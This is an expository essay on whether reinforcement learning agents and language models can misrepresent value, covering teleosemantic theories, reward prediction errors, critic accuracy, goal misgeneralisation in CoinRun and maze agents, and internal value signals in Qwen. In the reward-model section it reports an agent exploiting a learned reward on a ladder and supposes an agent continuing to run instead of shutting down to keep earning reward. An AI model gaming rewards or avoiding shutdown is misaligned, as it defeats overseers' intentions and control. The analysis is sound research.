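| Where the state is active | If it means "cheese here" | If it means "corner here" |
|---|---|---|
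| Corner with cheese | accurate | accurate |
| Empty corner | inaccurate | accurate |
| Cheese in the middle | accurate | inaccurate |
| Neither cheese nor corner | inaccurate | inaccurate |

The agent in the empty corner is therefore mistaken under one principle but not the other. Researchers can move the cheese to find out what the state responds to and predict where the agent will go, but the two principles would still assign the state different contents. Neander proposes her principle for perception, so it may not apply to states that evaluate outcomes. If it does, mistaken objectives are rarer, because a state that reliably responds to the wrong thing represents that thing correctly.

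Another option is to accept that there is no fact of the matter. David Papineau thinks this is unproblematic for simple creatures without separate beliefs and desires, and Bergman argues that some representations are indeterminate, much as some words are vague. Even an indeterminate state can be wrong, because a state that is active where there is neither cheese nor corner is inaccurate on both readings in the table. But it would be indeterminate whether the agent in the empty corner had made a mistake, which is the case people most want to settle.

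The chain of causes raises a similar problem. The designers' wishes led them to write a reward rule, the rule responded to cheese, the cheese produced a number, and the number changed the network. A state that training selected for its connection with any of these was also connected with the others. Dretske once suggested that a state is about a distant thing, rather than the signals that indicate it, if the creature can keep learning new ways to detect that thing, because then there is no fixed list of signals for the state to be about. An agent that only ever learns from one number lacks this flexibility, which makes it harder to argue that its states are about anything beyond that number.

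### Whether prediction errors represent value estimates as wrong

In *Reward Prediction Error Signals are Meta-Representational* (2014), Shea argues that the prediction errors a system uses to correct its estimates are *metarepresentations*, meaning that their correctness depends on the content of another representation. For example, the remark that the price on a tag is higher than last week is a metarepresentation because it concerns the tag's content, whereas the remark that the tag came from a cheap printer concerns only the tag itself.

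On Shea's account, a reward prediction error has two kinds of content. It describes how far the agent's estimate of the average reward for an action differs from the current feedback, and it directs the system to revise the estimate in proportion. If this is right, value estimates must have content too, because otherwise the error would have nothing to be about.

Evidence from brains fits this account well. When a monkey has learned to expect juice and none arrives, the dopamine cells that carry its learning signal become less active. The absence of juice is not unusual in itself, so the drop in activity seems to depend on what the monkey's brain had predicted.

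An outline of Shea's paper on PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers, shows that he also considers ways to deflate the claim. One is that a system might do without prediction errors. When the critic's estimate was 0.5 and the feedback was 0.9, a correction of a tenth of the error gave

0.5 + 0.1 × (0.9 − 0.5) = 0.54

A weighted average of the old estimate and the feedback gives the same result without computing the difference:

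0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.54

A system could therefore learn as if it had an error signal when it had none, so it's important to check how a particular system works. This possibility doesn't count against systems that do compute the difference. Programs with an actor and a critic usually do, because the actor also learns from it.

Another deflationary reading is that the signal is about the world, for instance that things have just gone better than usual. An intervention could test this reading against Shea's. Suppose researchers overwrite the critic's estimate of 0.5 with 1.2 and change nothing else. The error on the next step is then 0.9 − 1.2 = −0.3 instead of +0.4. The signal has changed sign although the maze and the agent's past are the same, and the new correction is the right one for the altered estimate, which favours Shea's reading.

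How the signal is used is also evidence about what it represents. Correcting an estimate requires information about that estimate, but making an action more likely may not. If an agent had no critic and used the signal only to strengthen actions, there would be much less reason to think the signal represented another representation.

Pain and Mann extend Shea's argument to theories on which the whole brain works by predicting its inputs, and take an error signal to indicate that a prediction was inaccurate by a certain amount. This is too strong when the prediction estimates an average. If entering a square ends the run and brings a reward of 1 or 0 with equal probability, an estimate of 0.5 is exactly right, yet every visit produces an error of +0.5 or −0.5. Shea's wording avoids this problem because it takes the signal to indicate that the estimate differs from the current feedback. On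 that wording, a prediction error doesn't by itself represent the estimate as wrong about its ultimate target.

### Reward as evidence of a hidden quantity

A system can correct an estimate using something other than what the estimate is about. For example, people correct their judgements of distance using the light that reaches their eyes, but those judgements are about distance, not light. According to *Evidentialism about Reward* (de Font-Reaulx, 2026), reward signals play the same role for judgements of value.

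He begins with a puzzle about what reward corresponds to in people and other animals. Reinforcement learning uses reward in two ways. Reward provides the signals that update an agent's estimates, and in a brain these signals should be simple and largely innate. Reward is also what the agent ultimately tries to obtain, which in people can include truth, fairness and their children's well-being. It is hard to find anything that plays both roles.

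*Nativism* identifies reward with the innate signals that food, sex and bodily harm set off. This suits the first job, but it implies that people pursue science and love only as a means to such signals, and that the best life would be spent pressing a button that produced them. Directly stimulating one's own reward signal is called *wireheading*, and people tend to regard similar behaviour, such as compulsive scrolling, as a problem to overcome.

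The *goal-based view* identifies reward with achieving goals that the agent has acquired. *Where does value come from?*, by Juechems and Summerfield, discusses such theories, in which animals compare their current internal states with desired ones. De Font-Reaulx objects that acquiring a goal looks like a form of learning, which already requires something to aim at. A goal such as proving a theorem also seems too sophisticated to serve the same function as a simple signal like the taste of sugar.

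His own view, *evidentialism*, assigns the two jobs to different things. Reward signals are evidence about *basic value*, a hidden quantity that the mind represents and tries to maximise. Food produces a reward signal, which leads to a representation of value, just as an object at some distance produces a signal in the retina, which leads to a representation of depth. In an online comment as paul_dfr, he contrasts this "evidential" reading of reward with the textbook "constitutive" one, on which the agent optimises for the signal itself.

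The formal model adds a hidden parameter θ (theta) to the standard framework. It fixes the basic value u of each step:

u_θ(s, a, s′)

Here s is the current situation, a is the action and s′ is the next situation. The agent never observes the true parameter, θ*. After each step it receives an observation o, whose probability depends on the step and on θ. The agent's target is the discounted sum of future basic value, not of future observations. Standard reinforcement learning is the special case in which the observation and the basic value are the same number.

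An agent could learn about θ by Bayes' rule, multiplying its credence in each hypothesis by how probable that hypothesis made the observation and then rescaling so that its credences add up to 1. Suppose the maze agent considers two hypotheses. Either reaching cheese has a basic value of 1 and reaching the corner has none, or the reverse. A pleasant signal follows 80 per cent of steps with a basic value of 1 and 20 per cent of steps with a basic value of 0. The agent starts with a credence of 1/2 in each hypothesis, reaches cheese in the middle of the maze and gets the signal. Its credence in the cheese hypothesis becomes

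(0.8 × 0.5) ÷ (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.8

It then estimates the basic value of reaching cheese there as 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8. After another such signal, its credence rises to about 0.94. If the cheese were always in the corner, both hypotheses would predict the signals equally well, and the agent's credence would stay at 1/2 however often it got there. Such an agent could represent its uncertainty about whether the cheese or the corner mattered, which an ordinary maze agent cannot do.

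An agent can also learn without Bayes' rule. It can use the ordinary temporal-difference method with the observation in place of the reward:

new V(s) = V(s) + α × (o + γV(s′) − V(s))

Here V is the agent's estimate and α (alpha) is the fraction of the error that it corrects. De Font-Reaulx gives a condition that is enough for the estimates to converge on the truth. The signal must be *conditionally unbiased*, meaning that for each kind of step its average equals that step's basic value:

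E[o given s, a, s′] = u_θ*(s, a, s′)

If reaching cheese has a basic value of 1 and produces signals of 0.5 and 1.5 equally often, individual signals mislead the agent, but the errors cancel out on average. The result assumes that the agent keeps a separate estimate for each situation. Large neural networks use the same weights for many situations, so the guarantee doesn't automatically apply to them.

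Learning fails when signals are systematically misleading. In de Font-Reaulx's example, an agent's real target is healthy eating, but its signals track sugar. Suppose an apple has a basic value of 0.6 and a signal of 0.4, while a doughnut has a basic value of 0.1 and a signal of 0.9. If each choice ends the episode, the estimates settle at 0.4 and 0.9, and the agent prefers the doughnut. Its prediction errors shrink to zero, so this learning process doesn't reveal the mistake, and more experience of the same kind reinforces it.

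The agent could still discover the error by inference. Someone who wants a doughnut may read that it contains 600 calories and want it less, without receiving a new reward signal. De Font-Reaulx takes this to show that inference can revise value representations directly. But it can do so only if the person already connects calories with basic value. If that connection came from the same misleading signals, inference might not help.

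Evidentialism also explains why a rational agent might refuse to wirehead. By producing its own reward signals, the agent would only be creating misleading evidence about what it wants. This result is significant for AI safety, but it applies to agents that represent where their signals come from. An ordinary critic that received tampered rewards would raise its estimates. Engineers would have to build in the distinction between signal and target, as in the 2016 framework of Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues. In that framework, the hidden quantity is explicitly what a human wants, and the machine is uncertain about it and learns about it from the human's behaviour.

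It is harder to explain why healthy eating would be the target of an agent whose signals have only ever tracked sugar. De Font-Reaulx defines basic value by its role in the mind, as a quantity that regulates motivation in proportion to its size. In the doughnut case, the agent's estimate regulates motivation, and this estimate follows sugar. The history of selection could make healthy eating the target, if evolution selected sugar signals because they went with nutritious food, but this brings back the problem of indeterminacy. Distance is an easier case, because anyone can check a judgement of distance with a tape measure.

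De Font-Reaulx denies that his view requires goodness to be a real property of the world. He imagines Kurt, who tries to maximise holiness. Kurt's belief in holiness can fully explain what he does even if nothing is holy. So evidentialism explains how an agent could treat its values as something to find out about, but de Font-Reaulx leaves open whether anything in the world makes value representations accurate.

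### Values as the best summary of reward

John Wentworth and David Lorell make a similar proposal in *We Don’t Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap*. They distinguish learning from learning *about* something, since a system can adapt its behaviour without an internal map of its surroundings. But people often say they thought they wanted something until they tried it, which suggests that they have beliefs about their own values and revise them. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that reward signals are the evidence for these beliefs.

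In their example, someone enjoys a dish called escamoles and concludes that it is good. On learning that escamoles are ant larvae, the person feels disgust and lowers this estimate. Later the person reflects that people tend to feel disgust at eating insects whatever they value, so the disgust is weak evidence about the person's own values, and partly raises the estimate again. Statisticians call this pattern *explaining away*. The pattern is better evidence for the proposal than the way people talk, because a system that merely adapted to its signals would have no reason to discount one after learning its cause.

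In *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter*, Wentworth and Lorell explain what these beliefs are about by comparing values to a fictional character. Harry Potter doesn't exist, but readers can discover things about him because many books and films depict a consistent character. Similarly, in their view, a person's values are whatever consistent valuation best summarises that person's reward signals. They accept that this could turn out false, because reward signals may not have a compact summary.

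This gives a clearer answer than de Font-Reaulx's to what fixes the target, but it lets an agent be wrong in fewer cases. If an agent's signals have always followed sugar, the best summary is that it values sugar, and it makes no mistake in choosing the doughnut. Occasional distortions, such as a drug rush, can still count as misleading because they don't fit the agent's other signals. But one commenter objects that some people who take a drug say they like it, and that calling the rush a distortion may only express disapproval. Another points to rats that dislike very salty water until they are short of salt. Their rewards change, but one could say they valued a stable bodily state all along. Whether the rats' values changed depends on the summary one chooses, and it isn't obvious that one summary will always be best.

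In the maze, the signals came only when the agent reached cheese in the corner. "It values cheese" and "it values the corner" summarise them equally well, so this proposal doesn't settle what the agent's state is about either.

### Goodness that doesn't depend on any agent

A goal state might instead represent its object as good in a sense that doesn't depend on what anyone wants or rewards. The agent in the empty corner would then be mistaken if reaching the corner isn't good. An agent that reached the cheese could also be mistaken, even if it got a perfect score and its designers were satisfied. Detecting this kind of error would take an ethical argument, because observing what the agent does and receives in the maze doesn't establish what is good.

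It is also hard to see how a state in the maze network could come to be about goodness. On a causal version of teleosemantics, goodness would have to affect which states training preserved. The reward rule responds to cheese, and training would have preserved the same states if cheese were worthless. Goodness could affect training indirectly if designers reward what they judge to be good and their judgements respond to what really is good. But the network's states would then be connected with the designers' judgements at least as closely as with goodness, so the problem of the chain of causes would arise again.

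Carruthers takes valence to represent adaptive value, which does not depend on what an organism happens to want. An animal can therefore be wrong about what has adaptive value, and biologists can find out when it is. A maze agent has nothing comparable unless some outcomes are good or bad for the agent itself. If the reward rule ends the run at the cheese, the reward does not depend on whether the agent ever runs again, so the rule gives no reason to count being switched off as bad for the agent.

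## Reinforcement learning agents: a wrong estimate or a different goal

If a critic's numbers are estimates of expected return, they are the easiest place to look for misrepresentation of value, because researchers can check them against the true expected return. Researchers can compute that return exactly in a small maze and estimate it by sampling in larger tasks.

### Why choosing the best option inflates its value

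Some errors come from how an agent uses its estimates. Many agents have no actor. They estimate the return of each action separately, choose the action with the highest estimate, and treat that estimate as the value of the situation. Suppose two actions are each truly worth 0, but noise makes each estimate +1 or −1 with equal chance. There are four equally likely combinations:

| Estimate for action one | Estimate for action two | Higher estimate |
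|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 |
| +1 | −1 | +1 |
| −1 | +1 | +1 |
| −1 | −1 | −1 |

The higher estimate averages (1 + 1 + 1 − 1) ÷ 4 = 0.5. Neither estimate is too high on average, but the agent overrates the situation by 0.5 because it uses the higher one, which is more likely to be too high. With ten such actions, the highest estimate is −1 only if all ten are, which has a 1 in 1,024 chance, so the average rises to about 0.998. Learning also passes the error back to earlier situations. With a discount of 0.9, it pulls the estimate for the previous situation towards 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, although that situation is also worth 0.

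The remedy is to keep two independent sets of estimates, using one to choose the action and the other to score it. Whichever action has the highest estimate in the first set, its estimate in the second is equally likely to be +1 or −1, so the average is 0 again. Double Q-learning is based on this idea. Employers face the same problem when they hire whoever did best in an interview. They should expect that person to do slightly worse at the job than the interview suggested, and a second panel that hasn't seen the first scores would give a fairer score.

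An agent of this kind can therefore systematically misrepresent returns even if its reward rule is exactly what its designers wanted. If the agent overrates every action equally, the error need not affect its behaviour. In actor-critic methods, the critic avoids this bias when it learns from the actions the actor takes rather than from the highest estimate, but it makes other errors.

### How accurate critics are

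Several recent measurements come from language models learning to solve mathematics problems. The model writes an answer one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, and gets a reward of 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. The value of a partial answer is therefore the probability that the model will finish it correctly. In *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2026) estimated this probability by having the model finish the same partial answer many times and counting how often it succeeded.

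The success rate often changed sharply from one point in an answer to the next, while the critic's estimate stayed almost flat and sometimes moved in the opposite direction. Li and colleagues found the same flattening in FrozenLake, a game in which an agent crosses a grid while avoiding holes. In this game, they could compare the critic's estimates with the true values. As they enlarged the grid without changing the training, the estimates became smoother and less accurate.

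Part of their explanation is that training compares every estimate in an answer with the same final result. Suppose the critic gives 0.2 early in an answer and 0.8 later, and the answer turns out to be correct. The squared errors are 0.64 and 0.04, which average 0.34. If the critic had given 0.5 both times, the average would have been only 0.25. In general,

average squared error = (average estimate − result)² + variance of the estimates

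and here 0.34 = 0.25 + 0.09. Variation within an answer thus counts against the critic, even when the chance of success really has changed. This can't be the whole explanation, because over all the answers the model might write, the true values still give the lowest average error. But a critic learns from a limited number of answers. Li and colleagues also found that neighbouring tokens lead to very similar adjustments, which can pull their estimates together. When they trained the critic on only three well-separated points in each answer, its error fell by 36 per cent at a point 30 per cent of the way through, and by smaller amounts later on.

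Critics may also lack the knowledge to judge a half-finished solution, because judging one requires much of what the model itself is still learning. In *Privy to the Foil*, Liang, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave the critic other attempts at the same problem, usually one correct and one incorrect. Its estimates predicted results better than an ordinary critic's. The smaller of the two language models they trained averaged 50.3 per cent on five mathematics tests with this critic, compared with 43.5 per cent with an ordinary one.

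Researchers often summarise a critic's quality as its *explained variance*:

explained variance = 1 − variance of (return − estimate) ÷ variance of return

An explained variance of 1 means that the critic predicts every outcome perfectly, and 0 means that it does no better than always predicting the average. In *Knowing When to Ask* (2026), the critics of two language models learning to use tools scored 0.52 and 0.48 after a warm-up, and 0.79 and 0.76 at the end of training. *EVPO* (2026) reports that the sign of the score reliably predicts whether a critic helps or harms training. But explained variance is a poor measure of misrepresentation. If the chance of success is 50% in every situation, a critic that always estimates 0.5 is exactly right but scores 0. Comparing the critic's estimate for each situation with the average outcome of many continuations from it avoids this problem.

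Errors in a critic can also train the model wrongly. *TPPO* (2026) shows that if the critic's estimate falls from one point in an answer to a later one while the true value rises, or the other way round, training reverses the order in which it credits the two points. Suppose the true chance of success rises from 0.3 to 0.6, the critic's estimate falls from 0.5 to 0.4, and the answer is correct. In the simplest setting, the credit at each point is the result (1 for a correct answer) minus the estimate. The true values would give credits of 0.7 and 0.4, but the critic's estimates give 0.5 and 0.6.

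### Reward models that mistake means for ends

When the reward comes from a reward model, that model can be wrong about what people prefer, and the critic can be wrong about the expected return. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) explains that the reward model normally stays fixed while the language model trains, but the critic has to keep up with the language model's changing behaviour. A critic could predict the reward model's scores perfectly even if those scores didn't match what people want.

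A reward model learned from people's choices can be wrong about their preferences. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives the example of an AI assistant that sees Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. If she prefers their taste, the assistant should cook vegetables more often, but if she dislikes them and eats them for her health, it should look for a healthier ice cream.

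Alice's choice depends on the value of eating vegetables, which includes the health she expects later. The common way of training reward models treats such choices as evidence of what is rewarding in itself. Marklund and colleagues prove that this can make a reward model learn the wrong function. When people compare single steps from the same situation, they may take into account everything they expect to follow. If they do, and there are enough comparisons to link all the situations, the reward model learns their value function, plus a constant, instead of their reward.

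Even a slight confusion of this kind can be disastrous. Marklund and colleagues imagine an agent that moves between three situations: waiting, a means and an end. Each time the agent tries to leave the waiting situation, it has a 1 in 100 chance of reaching the means, which has a reward of −1. From there it can stay as long as it likes or go on to the end, which has a reward of 100 and leads back to waiting.

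A full round takes 102 steps on average and brings a total reward of 99, or about 0.97 per step. Now suppose a reward model gives the means 5 instead of −1, which is only a twentieth of what it gives the end:

| | Reward for the means | Average per step if the agent keeps moving | Average per step if it stays at the means |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | −1 | 0.97 | −1 |
| Learned reward | 5 | 1.03 | 5 |

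An agent that maximises the learned reward therefore stays at the means. By the true reward it gets −1 per step, the worst average possible. To state the result generally, Marklund and colleagues describe a learned reward that mixes reward with value:

learned reward = (1 − β) × reward + β × value

Here β (beta) is the degree of confusion. Rescaling the learned reward or adding a constant to it makes no difference. For any β above 0, however small, the agent ends up with the worst average if the end is rewarding enough and the wait is long enough.

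Marklund and colleagues proved this only for their three situations, and they expect real reward models to mix reward and value less neatly. But they point to a 2018 experiment by Ibarz and colleagues with the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which the player has to cross a ladder to get a key. An agent trained on a learned reward climbed to the top rung and stayed there, because it kept earning learned reward there, whereas completing the level would have ended the game. Marklund and colleagues suggest that, similarly, if a person wanted an agent to shut down and the agent earned reward for steps towards doing so, it might keep running so that it could keep taking those steps.

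A high score for the top of the ladder is a reasonable estimate of value, since a player there is well placed to finish the level. The score is a mistake only because training uses it as a reward. The agent on the ladder may have estimated its own return correctly, because staying there earns it the most learned reward.

### Running past the coin

Goal misgeneralisation can happen even when the reward rule is correct. Langosco and colleagues demonstrated this with CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts at the left end of a level and earns a reward of 10 for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end, next to a wall. When the researchers moved it, the agent still avoided enemies and obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. In a similar experiment, an agent trained in mazes with the cheese in the top right corner went to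 that corner when the cheese was elsewhere.

In CoinRun, the agents missed the coin much less often when only 2 per cent of training levels had it in a random place. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a separate paper, reports that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to collect coins anywhere. The maze agent, however, continued to use the corner as a guide until the cheese could appear across quite a large area during training.

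These results show which training leads agents to the coin or the cheese, but not whether an agent that goes to the wrong place has misjudged something or learned a different goal.

### Inside the maze network

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* examines an agent trained with cheese in the top right five-by-five squares. The researchers tested it in about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and to the top right corner diverged. It reached the cheese in 71 per cent of them, so it didn't simply have the corner as its goal. The researchers could predict whether it would reach the cheese with 82 per cent accuracy from three distances between the cheese, the corner and the point where the routes split. The straight-line distance from that point to the cheese mattered even after they accounted for the number of steps, which suggests that seeing cheese nearby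 triggered the agent to pursue it.

Halfway through, the network has 128 *channels*, grids of activity that roughly match the layout of the maze. In eleven of them, activity was high where the cheese was. The researchers replaced the activity in these channels with activity from a different maze. This changed the agent's preferred move at the fork in 40 per cent of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11 per cent when it was in the same place. Raising a single number in one channel, out of 32,768 at that stage of the network, often sent the agent towards the matching part of the maze.

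This is good evidence that the channels influence the agent mainly by tracking where the cheese is. Other parts of the agent do this too, because moving the actual cheese redirected the agent more reliably than altering the channels did. The experiments also don't show that the channels represent the cheese as good. The cheese always gave the same reward, so the experiments couldn't distinguish a state that tracks the cheese from one that tracks how much the cheese is worth.

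The researchers also found a direction in the activity for the cheese and another for the corner. Subtracting the cheese direction made the agent less likely to go to the cheese, and the agent often acted as if it couldn't see the cheese, but adding the direction had no effect. Adding the corner direction drew the agent towards the corner, but subtracting it didn't keep the agent away. If each direction simply measured how much the agent valued a place, we would expect both adding and subtracting it to change where the agent went.

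### Plans without a price

Agents that plan offer a better chance of finding evaluations, because they have to compare routes before taking them. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent with no built-in planning procedure. It played Sokoban, in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. Using probes on the agent's internal activity, the researchers could predict whether it would later push a box off a given square, and in which direction. Together these predictions formed routes from boxes to targets. In one puzzle, the agent formed a short route that turned out to be blocked and replaced it with a longer one. The researchers could also make the agent follow a different plan by altering its activity to encode that plan.

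*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) found that the plan could be read directly from individual channels in a very similar network. High activity on a square in a "right" channel, for example, meant that the agent would push a box there to the right. Erasing what 59 such channels had stored from earlier steps reduced the number of puzzles the agent solved by 57.6 per cent, compared with 10.5 per cent for the other 37 channels.

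The network builds a route by extending activity forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Obstacles produce negative activity, which can spread back along a route and erase it. When two routes conflict, the one with stronger activity suppresses the other. Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that this activity works like a value function, but one that differs from the training reward. Each step the agent took in training reduced its reward by 0.1, so longer routes were worth less, but the activity in the channels doesn't reflect this penalty. The agent usually takes shorter routes because they connect a box to a target sooner, and the researchers used this to make it take the longer of two routes.

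Suppose one route takes ten steps and another takes twenty, and the activity for both is equally strong. The extra steps make the longer route's return 1 lower. If the activity estimates return, it is wrong about this difference. If it estimates only whether a route gets the box to the target, it may be entirely accurate. If it is a set of instructions to push the box right and then down, it is neither accurate nor inaccurate.

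### Four tests for the empty corner

The same choice arises for the agent that was trained with the cheese always in one corner and still runs there when the corner is empty. Suppose one of its internal states is strongly active on the way. The state might be a false estimate that cheese is ahead. It might be a true estimate that the corner is ahead, in an agent whose goal is the corner. Or it might be a command to go to the corner.

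An observer who sees only an agent's behaviour can easily mistake a false estimate for a different goal. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) discusses agents that propose targets for themselves and estimate whether they can reach them. It argues that correcting false estimates of what is reachable also reduces goal misgeneralisation, because the agent is then less likely to favour a bad target.

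Four tests could help to separate the three readings:

| Test | False estimate of cheese | True estimate of a corner goal | Command to go to the corner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show the agent that the cheese is elsewhere | the state changes | no change | no change |
| Let it keep learning, with cheese in the corner half the time | the state settles at a level that matches the average reward | no error to correct, though training may change the goal | the state grows stronger if no other route pays better |
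| Make cheese worthless without retraining the agent in the maze | the state weakens | no change | no change |
| Compare the critic's errors with the agent's actions | they match | they match if the critic shares the goal | they may differ |

None of these tests can remove every indeterminacy in what a state is about, but each can count against a reading.

#### News about the cheese

Researchers have made the most progress with the first test. The eleven channels in the maze network pass it, since their activity follows the cheese when it moves. This result rules out a fixed command to go to the corner, but not a command to go to the cheese, which would also have to change when the cheese moved.

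The critic in CoinRun fails the test. Langosco and colleagues compared its estimates for 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. They therefore seem to track the end of the level, not the coin. They were still wrong as estimates of return when the coin was missing from the end, because getting there no longer brought the reward. The critic's failure to respond to the coin is therefore evidence against a false belief about the coin, but not against a false estimate of reward.

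#### Correction by prediction errors

Prediction errors could help distinguish an estimate from a command, but only with the right schedule of rewards. If the agent keeps going to the corner and always finds it empty, the critic's estimate will fall, but the actor will also become less likely to go there, because it learns from the same errors. A command would therefore weaken just as an estimate would.

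Training would affect a value estimate and a command to go to the corner differently if there were cheese in the corner half the time. The estimate should settle at about 0.5 for the square next to the corner. If no other route yields more reward, training should keep strengthening the command until the agent almost always goes to the corner. Langosco and colleagues tested the maze agent in the new mazes without training it further there, so their results don't show how such training would have changed its states.

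The lasting preferences that Brown and Young found after a second stage of training are weaker evidence than a result of this test, though they look similar. For these agents, the mazes in the second stage contained only the new target. An agent trained to reach a blue ring and then a red cross would never have reached a blue ring without being rewarded, so nothing in its training would have contradicted its old preference.

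Brown and Young also found that an old preference could block a new one. If the two targets shared a feature, agents came to value the new feature much less than they otherwise would have. For instance, an agent trained on a black cross and then on a red cross should value red less than if the first target had not been a cross. The essay *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* describes a mechanism that would produce this result and calls it "finders keepers". Once something predicts a reward well, the prediction errors that would attach value to a later predictor disappear. For example, a child who has learned to want sweets doesn't start wanting certain brain signals after learning that sweets cause them.

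This mechanism would allow a mistaken objective to last. If the corner predicts the reward as well as the cheese does and the agent learns about the corner first, it may have no error left from which to learn about the cheese. An agent might also avoid the experiences that would correct its mistake. *Reward Function Design* gives the example of people who refuse an addictive drug because they don't want to become addicted. They assign the drug a low value although taking it would produce a high reward, and that reward can't change their estimate as long as they refuse the drug.

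#### Making the outcome worthless

The third test comes from experiments on animals. A rat learns to press a lever for food. Away from the lever, researchers then make the food unappealing, for instance by pairing it with illness. They return the rat to the lever but give it no food. If it presses less than before, its behaviour depends on what the food is now worth to it, but if it presses just as much, the lever itself seems to trigger the pressing.

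Researchers could similarly teach a maze agent in an open field that cheese now brings a reward of −1, then return it to the maze and record the state before it reaches any cheese. If the state weakened immediately, it would depend on what the agent had learned about cheese. Neither Langosco and colleagues' study nor later work on the maze network's internals included this step.

The result would be more informative if the state weakened, because a failure to weaken would not show that the state was a command. An ordinary critic's estimate might also fail the test, since the critic might store a high value for the square beside the cheese and not change it until the agent returned there.

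An agent is more likely to pass the test if it predicts an outcome and evaluates it separately. *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* proposes that brains do this. On its account, one part of the brain predicts that a plan will lead to eating, and another counts this prediction in favour of the plan when the person is hungry and against it when they are overfull. A change in hunger can therefore immediately change how the person evaluates the plan, without their trying it again. The test might measure whether an agent has this structure as much as whether its states are evaluative.

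#### Whether critic and policy err together

The fourth test is whether the agent's behaviour follows its evaluations. Langosco and colleagues ran it in CoinRun by making the wall at the end of the level permeable. The critic's estimate was highest just to the left of the wall, where the coin had usually been during training. An agent guided by these estimates should have stayed there or come back. Instead, the agent kept moving right and went through the wall all 114 times it got there.

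The critic and the actor therefore made different errors. The critic overrated the wall, while the actor kept moving right. This is strong evidence that the critic's estimate at that moment didn't cause the agent to run to the end, and it fits the view that the actor had learned something closer to a command to move right. The actor could still have contained evaluations of its own, separate from the critic's.

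*Represented but Not Used* (Luo, Pan and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap in language models. Three models navigated a five-by-five grid, seeing only the squares next to them but keeping a record of what they had seen. The researchers trained a probe to read from each model's activity how far from the goal each possible move would leave it, given the map so far. In 34 to 58 per cent of situations, depending on the model, the probe ranked the best move first but the model preferred a worse one. The reverse happened in less than 2 per cent. The researchers also tested models in a simulated online shop, where they estimated the value of clicking on a product by sampling what happened next. There, the corresponding figures were 40 to 44 per cent and 8 to 13 per cent.

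The probe learned from the correct answers and is not a critic, so its success doesn't show that the models evaluated their moves. They may have represented only distances. But the probe also worked when a wall made the obvious move wrong, which suggests that the models had computed something about the routes and not just the direction of the goal. Adding the probe's direction to the models' activity had little consistent effect on their choices. Directions based on how the activity naturally changed with the values of the options worked better. Using these to steer one model towards the options the probe favoured raised its average reward in the shop from 0.358 to 0.452.

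If the probe was reading information about value, the models often made bad moves because they didn't use that information. They would then resemble a driver who correctly judges that a closed road is the worse route but still turns into it out of habit.

The Sokoban agent may work differently. Taufeeque and colleagues think its critic probably estimates the return by counting the active squares in the channels that hold the plan. If so, the critic and the policy depend on the same internal states, and adding a false route to the plan should change both the agent's moves and its estimate of the return.

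## Language models: signals of how well a task is going

After training, a language model normally runs without a critic, so any estimate of its chance of success has to come from the network itself. Several studies from 2026 report internal activity that varies with how likely a model is to succeed at its current task. An estimate of this kind would have a fairly clear accuracy condition, because researchers can compare it with how often the model succeeds, as they do with a critic's estimates.

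### A direction for being on the right track

Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026), in *The Value Axis*, looked for an estimate of value in Qwen3-8B, a small open language model. They define value as the likelihood that the model's current strategy will achieve its goals. To find a direction in the model's internal activity that tracks value, they used examples from a guessing game in which a model's prospects changed at a known moment.

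The player receives a paragraph and has to rewrite it to meet a hidden criterion, such as containing a dash. After each attempt, the user replies only +1 or −1. The player has up to five attempts at each paragraph, and the criterion stays the same across paragraphs. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, wrote 300 of these games in the style of Qwen, so the researchers could decide when the player would work out the criterion. After working it out, the player met it at the first attempt on each new paragraph.

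The researchers then recorded Qwen's activity on the first paragraph after this discovery. Suppose the player writes "The shop was shut – we went home hungry." The player hasn't earned its point before the dash, but it has afterwards. The *value axis* is the average difference between the two parts:

value axis = average over games of (mean activity after meeting the criterion − mean activity before)

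The signal for any other text is how closely Qwen's activity lines up with this direction. On 25 new criteria, the signal was higher after the criterion was met than before it in over 95 per cent of word pairs, so it doesn't depend on particular criteria. But the words after the criterion was met also come later in the paragraph, so a signal that only tracked position might do well too. The results from outside the game are therefore more important.

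Jiang and colleagues tested Qwen on 455 problems from the AIME, a difficult mathematics competition. When they asked Qwen whether its answer was correct, the signal was higher on the reply "yes" than on "no". The pattern reversed when they asked whether the answer was incorrect, so the signal doesn't simply mark agreement. The signal was also lower in attempts where Qwen backtracked, using phrases like "Wait" or "Let me recheck", and it dropped sharply just before the backtracking.

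Steering had matching effects. When the researchers added the direction to Qwen's activity, Qwen more often predicted that a half-finished answer would turn out correct, backtracked less, and wrote shorter programs with fewer comments. Subtracting the direction did the opposite. This suggests that the signal is more than a command to carry on, since such a command would explain why Qwen backtracked less, but not so easily why its predictions changed. Several processes also seem to use the signal, as Grzankowski's test for a stand-in requires.

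It is less clear what kind of success the signal represents. Jiang and colleagues took correct solutions to 225 programming problems and damaged them in several ways. The signal was usually higher for the originals. But one kind of damage only replaced variable names with single letters, which makes a program harder to read without normally stopping it from working, and this lowered the signal more distinctly than real bugs did. That is a predictable error if the signal estimates whether a program works, but it may be right if the signal estimates whether a user will approve, since people prefer readable code. Success in the guessing game also meant approval.

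### A word that makes a model surer of its code

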